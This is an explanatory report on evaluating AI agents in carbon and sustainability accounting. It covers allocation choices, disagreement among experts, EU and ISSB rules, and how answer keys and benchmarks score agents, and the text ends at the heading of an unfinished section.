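# AI agents in sustainability and other regulated accounting: evaluation and oversight where experts disagree on the right answer

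## What the work consists of and where it needs judgement

Sustainability accounting measures and reports a company's effects on the environment and on people, much as financial accounting does for its money. Carbon accounting, its most numerical branch, covers greenhouse gases. The law requires many large companies to publish the results, and an outside practitioner then checks them.

Companies now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a goal over several steps using tools such as search, databases and spreadsheets. An agent can read thousands of purchase records, match each one to an emissions figure, add up the total and draft the paragraph that explains it. Someone then has to judge whether the agent did the job well, which is hard because two competent accountants with the same records can reach different totals, and each can justify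 the result under the rules. Financial accountants and auditors have faced a similar problem for much longer when valuing assets and providing for losses that have not happened yet, so their work is the natural comparison.

### How a company counts its emissions

The most widely used carbon accounting standard is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, according to a 2026 report by Birn, du Bois and colleagues for the data company S&P Global. The Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company releases directly from its boilers, furnaces and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat and steam it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions up and down the supply chain, including those from making the goods the company buys, transporting them, staff travel, and customers using and disposing of its products. Accountants express all of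 these emissions in carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which restates methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, normally over a century.

Before counting emissions, a company has to decide which operations are its own. The revised EU reporting standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) let it use either financial control or operational control as the test. If a firm runs a refinery day to day but another company has financial control, the operating firm counts all of the refinery's direct emissions in its Scope 1 under the operational control approach and none of them under the financial control approach.

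Very little of an inventory comes from measuring gas at a chimney. Mostly the accountant multiplies. An emission factor is the greenhouse gas assigned to one unit of an activity or material, such as a kilogram of steel, and the basic sum is:

emissions = quantity of the activity × emission factor

In an invented example, a company buys 5,000 kg of steel for 6,000 euros. With an emission factor of 2.0 kg CO2e per kilogram, the purchase comes to 10,000 kg CO2e. If the purchasing system recorded only the amount spent, the accountant has to use a factor per euro, say 1.2 kg CO2e, and gets 7,200 kg. The multiplication is right both times, but the factors differ. Accountants have many factors to choose from, which vary with the country, year, production route and database. Watershed, which sells carbon accounting software, advertises more than 500,000 of them.

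A company can calculate its emissions from electricity using either the average emissions of the local grid or the power it has contracted for, including certificates from a wind or solar farm. The Protocol currently calls for both figures. Under a proposed revision that Birn and colleagues describe, a certificate would count only if the renewable power came from a nearby source in the same hours as the consumption. A contract that brings a factory's reported emissions close to zero today might reduce them much less under that rule, even if nothing at the factory changed.

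Many emission factors come from life cycle assessment, a method that adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. The practitioner chooses a unit of comparison, such as one kilogram of wine, decides which stages to include, lists the materials and energy going in and the products and waste coming out, and uses the list to calculate effects such as warming or water pollution. A product carbon footprint is the part of this assessment that covers only greenhouse gas emissions, attributed to one product and measured in kilograms of CO2e.

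### One winery, several footprints

Emissions are harder to assign when one process makes two products. In an invented example, a winery process emits 1,000 kg CO2e and yields 800 kg of wine, worth 4,000 euros, and 200 kg of grape residue, worth 40 euros as animal feed. Someone must decide how much of the 1,000 kg CO2e to assign to the wine.

Dividing the emissions of a shared process among its products is called allocation, and there are several respectable ways to do it. By mass, the wine gets 80% of the emissions because it makes up 800 of the 1,000 kg of output. By value, it gets just over 99% because it accounts for 4,000 of the 4,040 euros. A practitioner can also avoid splitting the emissions. The residue replaces other animal feed, so if producing that feed would have emitted 100 kg, the practitioner subtracts that amount as a credit and assigns the remaining 900 kg to the wine. Somebody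 who regards the residue as plain waste would assign the wine all 1,000 kg of emissions.

| Method | Emissions assigned to the wine | Footprint per kg of wine |
|---|---|---|
| Split by mass | 800 kg | 1.00 kg CO2e |
| Credit for replaced feed | 900 kg | 1.13 kg CO2e |
| Split by value | 990 kg | 1.24 kg CO2e |
| Residue treated as waste | 1,000 kg | 1.25 kg CO2e |

The vats, fuel and grapes are the same in every row, but the lowest and highest figures differ by a quarter, enough to reorder a buyer's list of low-carbon wines.

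ISO 14044, the international standard on life cycle assessment, ranks the options. The practitioner should first try to avoid allocation, either by separating the process into parts or by widening the analysis to include what the by-product does. If that isn't possible, the practitioner should split the impacts according to a physical relationship, and use something like economic value only if that fails too. Experts can still disagree about when a step is feasible, and about whether crediting the by-product for the feed it replaces is a fair way to widen the analysis. One study of expert disagreement had six experts assess a single wine.

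Birn and colleagues argue that this looseness was deliberate. Standard setters wanted rules that would work across many industries, and flexible rules helped companies start reporting at all. They object that buyers now want to compare products and can't. As an example of how much a boundary set by law can matter, they cite the EU's carbon charge on imports, which took effect in January 2026. It counts emissions from the electricity used to make cement and fertiliser, but not iron, steel, aluminium or hydrogen.

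### Three kinds of question

The winery calculation mixes three quite different sorts of question, and most of the disputes over grading AI agents turn on keeping them apart.

Some parts of the work have a ground truth, a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so an agent's answers can be checked against it. For example, 4,000 divided by 4,040 is 0.990, the invoice gives a weight in either kilograms or tonnes, and the database either lists a certain factor for French electricity in a certain year or doesn't.

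The 100 kg credit is an estimate. There is presumably a fact about what farmers would have fed their animals without the residue, and what producing that feed would have emitted, but nobody can observe it because it didn't happen. Much of Scope 3 has a milder version of this problem. A supplier's factory releases a definite quantity of gas, but the supplier never metered it or won't share the figure.

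The rules permit either mass or value, so even perfect measurements of every vat of wine would not settle which to use. Disagreement over a permitted choice like this can shrink only if the rules change or practitioners agree on an approach, whereas better data can reduce disagreement over an estimate.

Some answers are still unacceptable. An accountant who splits by mass one year and by value the next, choosing whichever makes the wine look better, breaks the requirement to be consistent. A useful standard is whether an answer is defensible, meaning that a competent practitioner could justify it under the applicable rules and evidence, even if others would choose a different one. Tests of AI systems usually apply a narrower standard, the reference answer, which the test treats as correct and which one or more experts have usually written. On a checkable question, the defensible answer and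 the reference answer are the same. But if the test's author split by mass, an agent that reaches 1.24 for the wine by a defensible method fails, as does an agent that reaches 1.24 by misreading an invoice.

Financial accounting has the same two troublesome kinds. Under the international standard IAS 36, a company must write an asset down, or "impair" it, when the value in the books exceeds the amount it could recover from the asset. That amount is the higher of what a sale would bring, after costs, and the value in use, which is the present value of the cash the asset will generate. For cash flows CF in each future year t, and a discount rate r:

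value in use = sum over t of CF(t) / (1 + r)^t

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plant is recorded in the books at 10 million euros, would sell for less than its value in use, and should bring in 1.5 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 7%, the value in use is about 10.5 million and there is no loss to report. At 9%, it is about 9.6 million and the company must report a loss of roughly 370,000 euros. The cash flow figures are estimates of real amounts that nobody can observe yet, and a discount rate that suits their risk is hardly easier to determine. The rules also let the accountant choose between projecting a single most likely stream of cash, with the risk included in the discount rate, and weighting several scenarios by their probability.

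Ten years later the actual cash flows will be known, and they will differ from the forecast. The original figure still wasn't a mistake if it was reasonable on the evidence at the time. Similarly, the European Commission says companies can update their estimates of what climate change will cost or earn them in the light of new information without having made a reporting error. Later outcomes are therefore a poor test of whether the original judgement was sound.

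### Materiality and assurance

A company also has to judge what to report. Materiality is the test of whether a matter is important enough that it must be reported or corrected. Under the EU standards, it covers both the company's effects on people and the environment and the effects of sustainability matters on the company's finances. A bottler in a dry region might find water material on both counts, while a software firm might leave it out.

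The 2026 revision leaves more of this judgement to the company. The Commission now states that companies "shall not" report information that is not material, outside certain defined circumstances, where earlier advice had said only that they need not. It allows a "top-down" assessment, so a company can generally avoid judging each impact, risk and opportunity separately. It also gives companies more discretion over when to consider particular geographical contexts, and lets managers decide which pollutants matter by assessing the company's activities and sector. The revised standards are much shorter, with fewer mandatory data points that a test can check against a list. *Navigating the revised ESRS*, a guide by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, puts the reduction in these data points at about 60%, though the firm doubts that the workload will fall in proportion.

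Assurance is an independent practitioner's conclusion on whether readers can rely on the reported information. Its strictest common form is an audit of financial statements. EU sustainability reports get a lighter form, limited assurance, in which the practitioner does less testing and concludes that nothing came to light to suggest a material misstatement. Practitioners also use materiality to decide which errors are large enough to need correcting. The Commission has clarified that "fair presentation", the overall standard a report must meet, applies to the sustainability statement as a whole and not to each data point. An assurance report therefore does not certify that any particular footprint is the right one.

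### The rules in December 2026

The EU has the most detailed regime and has just cut it back. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, entered into force on 18 March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write it into national law. Mandatory reporting now applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees on average and net turnover above 450 million euros, according to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The directive also provides an exemption for 2025 and 2026 for companies that had already started reporting but now fall below the thresholds. About 85% of companies have been released from the obligation, according to XBRL International's *CSRD Revisions and Digital Reporting* (2026).

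The revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) entered into force on 10 November 2026. Companies must use them for financial years starting in 2027 or later. For 2026, they can use the old standards, the old standards with some of the new reliefs, or the new standards, and they must state which version they applied. Anyone writing an answer key for a 2026 report would first have to check which version the company chose.

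Suppliers with fewer than 1,000 employees may now decline requests for information that go beyond a shorter voluntary standard, according to Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). From financial year 2027, this limit applies to the large companies that request the information. The rule spares small firms a good deal of paperwork, but large companies will probably estimate more of their Scope 3 emissions from averages.

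Outside the EU, the main reference is a pair of standards, IFRS S1 and S2, which the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued in June 2023. They bind a company only where a government or regulator has adopted them. S2 calls for disclosure of Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. The ISSB defines materiality more narrowly than the EU does, as information that could influence investors and lenders. California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, passed in 2023, covers companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. As enacted, it requires them to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions starting in 2026 and Scope 3 emissions starting in 2027. The state's Air Resources Board sets the filing dates. Business groups sued in 2024 to block the law.

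### What agents do now

The broadest recent account of agents in finance is *The agentic shift*, written by Alistair Brisbourne and published in December 2026 by the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body. It draws on interviews and roundtables with finance leaders, auditors, fraud examiners, technologists and others in the UK, the US, Europe and China, so it records what practitioners see and worry about but doesn't measure how common any use is. Umesh (2026), in *Reliability and control risks hold back AI agents in finance, ACCA finds*, reports that the early uses are fairly narrow: investigating why a balance moved, evaluating anomalies, retrieving how the company treated a similar item before, and running the agent features that accounting software now includes. ACCA wants each agent to have clear limits, its own identity in the company's systems and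 a named human owner. A Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *ACCA:會計專業判斷是確保AI安全應用關鍵*, lists the six recommendations, one of which is that companies should count the cost of human review when they calculate what an agent saves.

The ACCA report also contains the maxim that in accounting "mostly correct" is still wrong. This is fair for accounts that fail to balance, but it helps less with an allocation method or an impairment, where "correct" has no agreed meaning.

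The agents are already very good at checkable work. *Governance gaps constrain finance AI adoption* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that ACCA cites APEX-Accounting, a benchmark of realistic month-end closing tasks, on which the best model passed fewer than a quarter of its attempts but met many of the individual criteria. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a study by Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, Barton (2026) gave simplified versions of four such tasks to 12 licensed accountants who averaged about five and a half years' experience. They also did poorly, scoring about 37%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes, while most of the human attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

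The study was small, with twelve people and four tasks, and the tasks were hard for humans. They were originally designed to trip up models, with compounding requirements that meant one overlooked number could ruin a score. A junior accountant was expected to get about 30%. Barton also acknowledges that the tasks left out client communication, asking the right questions and the background knowledge people build up in a job. Still, the results show fairly clearly that on well-defined tasks with a ground truth, the best models now beat qualified junior staff at a small fraction of the cost.

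Most public evidence on agents in carbon accounting comes from vendors. Watershed says its agents convert units, remove duplicates, repair broken formulas, reconcile overlapping datasets, fill gaps "with documented assumptions" and answer questions about what drove a change in emissions. One customer reports saving about 12 weeks a year, and the company says its test customers got to usable data in 80% less time. These figures measure speed, not how often another competent accountant would have filled the gaps differently.

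O'Bannon (2026), in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*, reports that AI has also moved past operational tasks into the financial estimates and judgements that external auditors review. Auditors are using agents too. EY has rolled them out across its global audit operations, according to ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026), and KPMG has run a trial audit with them. Audit regulators have begun to issue guidance.

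Silverfin, which sells software to accounting firms, says that impairments, provisions and the question of whether a business can keep going are not "waiting to be looked up". It proposes that the agent pull the data, assemble comparable cases, flag anomalies and draft the rationale, then hand the prepared decision to a person. But preparation also requires judgement, because the choice of comparable cases partly determines the valuation.

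Filling in a missing electricity bill also takes judgement. Suppose a site has no reading for March. It used 40,000 kWh in February, 30,000 in April and 42,000 in March of last year. An agent that averages the neighbouring months enters 35,000, and one that copies last year enters 42,000, a fifth more. Either assumption is easy to document and may be defensible, but by the time a person reviews the total, the estimate is one cell among several thousand and looks like the rest.

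## How far experts disagree, and why

Companies seldom pay for the same footprint twice, so two accountants who fill the same gap in the electricity records differently will probably never find out. Researchers have to set up the comparison on purpose. Scrucca, Baldassarri and colleagues (2020) made one in *Uncertainty in LCA*, using a bottle of red wine from an Italian winery. Six life cycle assessment practitioners worked independently from the same inventory, and each calculated six kinds of environmental impact, from the vineyard to the discarded bottle.

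Their first results differed considerably, and so did their methods. Once all six adopted the same processes and the same system boundaries (the stages of the wine's life that the calculation covers), their results were comparable in every category. Some spread remained because they had picked different datasets for the same process. For example, one person might use a European average for making glass and another an Italian figure.

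Andrew Dumit, who works on product footprints at Watershed, says in a talk, AI Engineer's *Respect the Process* (2026), that the study's results varied by up to 50%. His slide gives a range of 0.97 to 1.49 kg CO2e, which puts the highest figure about 54% above the lowest, roughly twice the gap between methods in the invented winery. Dumit treats this as a single result from "the exact same data", although the study had two stages and the practitioners chose some of their own datasets. Watershed elsewhere stresses how much the experts' allocation approaches varied. Allocation may well have been among the early differences in method, but Scrucca and colleagues emphasize boundaries, processes and datasets. The study covered only six people and one product, so it can't establish how large such a spread usually is.

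To measure the variation, Scrucca and colleagues borrowed a standard from laboratory testing, ASTM E691. It separates the spread in one person's results when they repeat the work (s_r) from the spread between people (s_L), and combines them into an overall spread (s_R):

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

The repeatability limit is 2.8 times s_r, and two results from the same person should differ by more than that only about one time in twenty. The reproducibility limit, 2.8 times s_R, is the equivalent for results from two different people. The method treats practitioners like laboratories testing the same material. That suits mistakes such as misreading a table, but it fits poorly when two people deliberately drew the boundary in different places.

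### The range for biofuels

Biofuel studies disagree far more widely. *Challenge clusters facing LCA in environmental decision-making* (McManus, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) cites a statistical review of ethanol made from woody or straw-like plant material. Average direct emissions in the studies reviewed ranged from −56 to 163 g CO2e per megajoule of fuel. A negative figure means the calculation credits the fuel with removing or avoiding more greenhouse gas than it emits. Petrol comes to roughly 90 on the same measure, so the ethanol appears to reduce greenhouse gases overall in some studies and to be much worse than petrol in others.

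Some of this range reflects real differences between fuels, because the studies covered different plants, yields and soils. Nobody asked a group of experts to assess the same litre of fuel. The range therefore doesn't quite show how widely replication studies vary, although *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate that.

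McManus and colleagues also report comparisons that hold the fuel constant. One analysis put emissions from British wheat ethanol at 51 g per megajoule when it allocated them by energy content, 64 by economic value, and 68 when it credited the by-product for what it replaced. The choice of method alone raised the result by a third. For electricity from rapeseed, the calculated saving against a reference case was 16% by economic value and 33% by energy content. Crediting the by-product gave a saving of 21% if it replaced soy and 60% if it replaced peas. A hypothetical subsidy rule requiring a 30% saving would accept the same power station under two of these calculations and reject it under the other two.

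McManus and colleagues describe two calculation tools whose emission factors differ slightly. A producer who picks the more favourable tool could improve a biofuel's calculated performance by 20 to 35% without changing anything in the plant.

### Six ratings of the same companies

Sustainability ratings offer a much larger sample. Agencies sell investors scores for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared how six agencies rated the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99 between agencies. Some companies in the top tenth on one agency's ESG scale were below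 average on another's.

To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score, then estimated the weights that best reproduced the agency's overall rating:

rating of a company ≈ sum over categories of (weight × category score)

This simple formula accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in each agency's ratings, so they could use it to divide up the disagreement between any two agencies:

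- Scope divergence arises when one agency considers lobbying, say, and the other ignores it.
- Measurement divergence arises when both consider labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- Weight divergence arises when they attach different importance to the same category.

On average across the fifteen pairs of agencies, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weight 6%. Measurement remained the largest contributor with 2017 data and with a different set of categories. In a second analysis, based on regression, scope was just as important as measurement, so the exact split is less certain than the finding that weights matter little.

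Some of the measurement divergence concerns plain facts. Public records show whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board, yet the agencies' scores for this correlated at only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme, the correlation was 0.92. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect": an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, after they controlled for the company and the category. It may arise because analysts specialise in companies and carry a general impression from one topic to the next, or because some agencies refuse a good score to any company that leaves the relevant question blank, whatever its performance.

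The 56% attributed to measurement is not an error rate, however, because it includes defensible choices about what to look at as well as wrong facts. Most agencies don't share their raw data, so the researchers matched indicators by topic. This means an agency that judges labour practices by staff turnover can be compared with one that uses court cases, although both are reasonable evidence.

ESG scores also differ because agencies choose different comparison groups. According to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026), this peer-group effect explains 30% of industry-level differences in scores, about as much as differences in measurement do. Scores diverge especially widely for private companies and those with complex ownership. These companies disclose little, so agencies rely more on industry benchmarks.

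### Auditors with the same case

Materiality estimates can depend on the auditor and the audit firm as well as the client, although readers of accounts commonly expect every firm to set the same level for a given client. In a laboratory experiment, 494 auditors from five of the then Big Six accounting firms estimated materiality for a case study. The researchers randomly assigned each auditor a client of high integrity and competence, a client low in both, or a client with no explicit evaluation of either. The estimates varied with this information, as they should, but also with the auditor's experience, moral judgement and firm.

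Even senior reviewers often disagree about an auditor's work, though the profession expects them to agree because they have similar expertise (Johnson-Snyder, Erkan-Barlow and colleagues, *Decision Making by Expert Reviewers in Auditing*, 2024). Sustainability reports may make agreement harder still. Researchers understand fairly well how auditors decide whether a sum of money is material, according to *Comparing Auditors’ and Users’ Materiality Judgments* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), but the spread of ESG disclosures could call that understanding into question.

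Agreement can also grow for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In an experiment at a state auditor's office, staff auditors agreed more the longer they had worked with the same group or superior. This may be because they were learning to do the job better or because they were learning what their superior preferred.

### Four sources of disagreement

Two professionals may give different answers because someone made a mistake, one of them judges the same case differently at different times, they had different information, or the rules permit a choice. Often several of these causes affect the same figure, and each calls for a different test.

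A mistake is an answer that its author would withdraw after seeing the record. Watershed's climate scientists found mistakes in the answer key to a public test of matching purchases to emission factors. For example, the key paired "key lime" with a database entry called "lime", whose description shows that it refers to quicklime, a caustic solid used in construction.

Inconsistency is harder to spot because each answer can look sensible by itself. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) discuss doctors and judges who decide the same kind of case differently in the morning and the afternoon. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman explains that noise shows up only in a set of judgements, and cites fingerprint analysts who judged the same print differently at different times. Researchers can test for inconsistency by giving people a case they have already seen, preferably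 without telling them. Haron did this in a study of British auditors' views on payroll controls, in which external and internal auditors each judged eight cases. Six were common to everyone and tested agreement between auditors, while a repeated case tested whether each auditor was consistent.

A measure of agreement between auditors is easy to misread unless the auditors also score the same cases twice. If auditors' scores correlate at 0.8 with their own earlier scores, then the scores of two auditors with identical views and the same inconsistency would also correlate with each other at about 0.8. If the measured correlation between two auditors is 0.75, their views hardly differ, and discussing their principles would achieve little.

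If experts agree once they all have the same file, they disagreed because they had different information. The answer key with the mistake about limes also matched "rice" to basmati rice and counted the non-basmati entry as wrong. Watershed treats this as a question with more than one reasonable answer, which is fair when the record just says "rice". But the company that bought the rice can presumably find out what kind it was, and then only one of the two entries fits.

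A disagreement comes from a permitted choice when both people have the same facts, stand by their answers on a second attempt, and can each point to a rule that allows what they did. The wheat ethanol figures of 51, 64 and 68 g differ because of permitted choices. Estimates such as the winery's feed credit fall between missing information and permitted choice, because the practitioner has to pick an assumption until better evidence is available.

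| Source | How to detect it | Discussion | More data | A tighter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Compare the answer with the record | Removes it if somebody notices | Helps only by exposing it | Helps little, though required checks catch some |
| Inconsistency | Repeat the case with the same person | Settles one case, not the next | Helps little | Reduces it by fixing the procedure |
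| Different information | Give everyone the same file and ask again | Removes it if people share what they know | Removes it | Helps if it forces disclosure |
| Permitted choice | Ask each person for the rule and the reason | Removes it only if somebody changes their mind | Does not remove it | Removes it by banning the alternatives |

In the second stage of the wine study, six people worked to a tighter standard, with agreed boundaries and processes, and their results converged. *Controversy and consensus* (2025) reports a more modest outcome from a larger discussion, in which a network of life cycle assessment specialists met to consider six themes in assessing new technologies. They agreed on the value of life cycle thinking and the need to be open about limitations, but disagreements remained on each theme, and they still wanted clarity on how to define a robust assessment. Donaldson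 and colleagues point out that the field has no widely accepted procedure for settling such disputes.

Tighter standards also have a drawback, because practitioners who follow the same rule will agree on an answer that may not be sensible. Several regulators have written detailed rules for biofuels, and McManus and colleagues complain that the rules don't transfer. The EU's method allocates emissions by energy content. A biogas plant also produces digestate, a valuable residue with almost no energy content, so the EU method would assign digestate almost no emissions.

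### Is the divergence poor practice?

Much of the divergence concerns things that people could simply get right, which supports the view that most of it is poor practice. Agencies disagree, for example, about who chairs a board. In a review of early studies of corn ethanol, the least favourable study put emissions at nearly 120 g per megajoule, about 30% worse than petrol. McManus and colleagues note that those early studies assigned none of the refinery's emissions to its co-products and used outdated data for key industrial processes. Changing only the background database can alter a study's conclusions, according to *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026), and researchers often publish results without the inventory that readers need to check whether the datasets fit. Managers can be unaware of the problem for years. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that analysts at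 one investment firm differed by 44% on average over the same data, which surprised the firm's leaders.

Berg and Koelbel make a statistical version of this argument. They assume that each ESG rating is a noisy measurement of a company's true performance, and use the other agencies' ratings to correct for the noise. This raises the estimated effect of ESG performance on share returns, with a median increase of 2.1 times. One would expect a stronger effect after the correction if the ratings all measure the same thing. But the correction relies on two assumptions, that the ratings do measure the same thing and that the agencies' errors are unrelated, and the other side disputes the first.

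*Noise* defines noise as variation in judgements that *should* be identical, but it isn't obvious that two accountants should produce identical figures when the rules allow different methods. Two rating agencies also need not share a view of what makes a company good. Berg and colleagues accept differences of scope and weight as legitimate, and possibly desirable, because investors care about different things. They object to differences in measurement because they think ratings should rest on objective observations. In a later article with the same title, Berg (2025) adds that the divergence will persist because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome.

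Life cycle assessments can also differ because they serve different purposes. McManus and colleagues contrast an assessment of a whole farm with an assessment of one crop. Measures that shrink the farm's overall footprint won't necessarily produce a low-carbon crop. The two assessments draw different boundaries because they answer different questions, and both can be valid. Requiring a single method would remove the disagreement, but it would also leave one of the questions unanswered.

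Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) also oppose standardising the ratings. They argue that this would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and remove any incentive to improve it. The same objection would apply equally to proposals to harmonise ratings with AI. Berg prefers to standardise what companies disclose and leave agencies free to interpret it. This would address disagreements caused by differing information while still letting agencies make different permitted choices, which seems about right for ratings. It would help less with product footprints, because a buyer comparing two suppliers needs them to have used the same boundary as well as disclosed the same facts.

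None of these studies separates all four sources, so they can't establish what share of the divergence is error. The wine study suggests that choices of boundary and process can greatly affect footprints even when people work from the same inventory. The ratings research gives the critics more support, since the agencies disagree about matters of public record. On either view, a permitted choice is much easier to defend when the practitioner has disclosed it, and many don't disclose enough. McManus and colleagues describe a review of more than 40 studies of rapeseed biodiesel. All of them met a baseline for detail on methods, data and assumptions, but only 28 were transparent enough to compare.

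## The view that expert answer keys are good enough

The simplest way to test an agent is to write down the right answers in advance and count how many it gets. People who favour this method can accept that experts disagree and still argue that reference answers from competent people are good enough to separate good systems from bad ones, and that the alternatives cost far more.

An experienced practitioner needs ten minutes or more to match one purchased material to an emission factor, according to *Criteria for Credible AI-assisted Carbon Footprinting Systems* (Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, 2025), and a large company may buy more than 10,000 different materials. Checking that many answers by hand would take one person most of a working year, and someone would have to repeat the work whenever the developer changed the software. With an answer key, experts do the work once. Watershed reruns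 its tests every week, partly because the company supplying the underlying model may alter it without notice, according to the supplementary material for *Evaluation Criteria for AI-Assisted Product Carbon Footprinting Systems* (Ulissi, Dumit and colleagues, 2026).

In *Using AI to assess corporate climate transition disclosures*, Colesanti Senni, Schimanski and colleagues (2025) tested a tool without an answer key. The tool checks companies' climate plans for 64 pieces of information, and they recruited 28 people from 26 institutions, including regulators, investors and campaign groups, to rate its answers. The participants gave 396 ratings and were mostly satisfied, but some wanted more detail and others a broader overview. This feedback is useful, but a developer who changed the tool would have to ask all 28 people to rate its answers again.

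A key also lets a developer see which parts of a system improve its answers. *Owl*, Watershed's 2026 conference paper on its matching system, reports defensible answers for 90.7% of 1,039 items. Without the instructions specific to carbon accounting, the figure fell to 81.7%, and simpler methods that don't use agents reached 68.3%. Some of the reference answers are surely debatable, but the key would have to be very bad to account for the 22-point gap between the full system and the simpler methods.

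Keys are most valuable for catching gross errors. A wrong emission factor still gives an ordinary-looking number, so a reader can't spot the mistake from the total. *Quality-Aware Automation for LCI Database Mapping*, a companion paper, calls this "silent" error. When Watershed first tried its system on Amazon's public test set, the system often matched packaged beef to foods such as tofu, which has a far smaller footprint. The system's instructions gave too much weight to how processed an item was. The team used a key to find this fault and then fixed it.

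### How researchers build and score a key

Amazon's test set is named after Parakeet, a matching tool that Balaji, Domingo and colleagues (2024) first presented at a workshop. Balaji, Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the full version in *Emission Factor Recommendation for Life Cycle Assessments with Generative AI*. A language model rewrites a cryptic purchasing record in plain words, a search finds up to ten similar entries in an emission factor database, and the model picks one and explains why. For detailed product-level factors, this took about 17 seconds and cost about four cents per item.

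Three trained annotators reviewed each item independently. They could pick an entry from the system's shortlist or say that none fitted, that the record was unclear, or that they weren't sure. The majority answer went into the key. One person's answers would have been unreliable. A co-author who was new to the field matched 55 items to industry categories by hand, and when he rechecked some of his earlier matches, he disagreed with 40% of them.

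The three annotators agreed 94.5% of the time on food ingredients, but they could see the system's recommendation while they decided, and they never saw the thousands of entries outside the shortlist. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the answer key. "No match" was also the right answer for 82% of the 1,956 ingredients, so annotators who randomly said "no match" that often would agree about two-thirds of the time.

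"No match" was so common because the rules required an emission factor to cover everything done to the product. Matching wine to an entry for grapes counted as an error, because that entry leaves out the winemaking. Under this rule the system got 71.0% of the food items right, but it got 98.1% of the 354 items that had a valid match. Both figures describe the same answers, and a reader's opinion of the system will largely depend on which one they see first.

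A right-or-wrong count also treats all wrong answers the same, so Balaji and colleagues measure how far the chosen factor is from the one in the answer key as well. If the key gives 0.77 kg CO2e for a kilogram of lentils and the system picks an entry at 0.71, the answer counts as wrong, but the error is only 7.8%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing ESG Intelligence*, dealt with expert disagreement by keeping it out of the key. Their benchmark for ESGAgent, a system that researches and writes sustainability reports, has three levels:

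- Level 1 has 132 short questions from practice material for a professional certificate in ESG investing.
- Level 2 has 114 questions that take three to five steps and may involve documents, spreadsheets, audio or video.
- Level 3 has 45 report-writing tasks with no key, which four language models and human experts score instead.

The researchers checked by hand that every question on the first two levels has exactly one answer. They complain that an earlier benchmark, ESGenius, included a four-option question where the source text partly supported at least two of the options.

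ESGAgent answered 207 of the 246 keyed questions correctly (84.15%), and the best model working alone, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 199 (80.89%). ESGAgent runs mainly on that same model, so the comparison is a fair test of what the added tools and planning contribute. But the margin is only eight questions, and another set of 246 might have reversed it. The evidence for the planning component is firmer, since removing it cut the Level 2 score from 88 correct answers to 73. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but anyone can test them on the same questions. The first two levels have a clean key because the researchers kept only questions with one answer, so a high score there is little evidence of how the agent would handle the winery.

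### When the reference is another estimate

Nobody can write an answer key for a whole product footprint as they can for multiple-choice questions, so Zhang, Schulz and Iyer (2025), in *Sustainability assessment using multimodal AI agents*, used published footprints instead. Their system starts with only the name of an electronic device. One agent works out which kinds of component the footprint should include, and another searches for the data, including photographs of dismantled devices from US regulatory filings and the repair site iFixit. Image software identifies the chips and measures the circuit board, and the system multiplies each part by an emission factor. Collecting the data takes less than a minute, while an expert might need weeks or months.

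The researchers scored it by average percentage error:

error = average of |estimate − reference| / reference

For iPhones, the estimates differed from Apple's published figures by 18% on average. For seven other product categories, they came within 5% to 19% of the manufacturers' figures. The paper's headline claim that the system gets "within 19%" of expert assessments comes from these comparisons. The iPhone figure is an average, so some phones were further off.

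Apple's figure comes from a life cycle assessment, which has its own boundaries and assumptions. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that error margins in expert assessments range from 20% to threefold. If a manufacturer reports 60 kg CO2e for a phone and a second, equally competent team would have reported 72, an agent that arrives at 72 is scored as 20% wrong. An agent could also get a perfect score by making two mistakes that cancel out and arriving at 60.

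A system can also match a reported footprint because it has learned the company's method. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated a computer's footprint from those of similar models. Using Asus's published figures, they came within about 12% on average for other Asus products. To get within 17% for Dell, they first had to adjust the estimates to the spread of Dell's own figures. They note that reported footprints vary considerably between companies because of differences in boundaries and other modelling assumptions.

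These are reasons to read "within 19%" as about as close to the manufacturer's figure as another expert might get, which is still impressive for a system with no access to confidential data. Watershed's separate tool for modelling whole products had a median error of 33% against 269 environmental product declarations, which are published footprints that a third party has verified. Ulissi and colleagues say zero error isn't the goal, because declarations for the same product can differ substantially under different rules.

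### Watershed regrades the test

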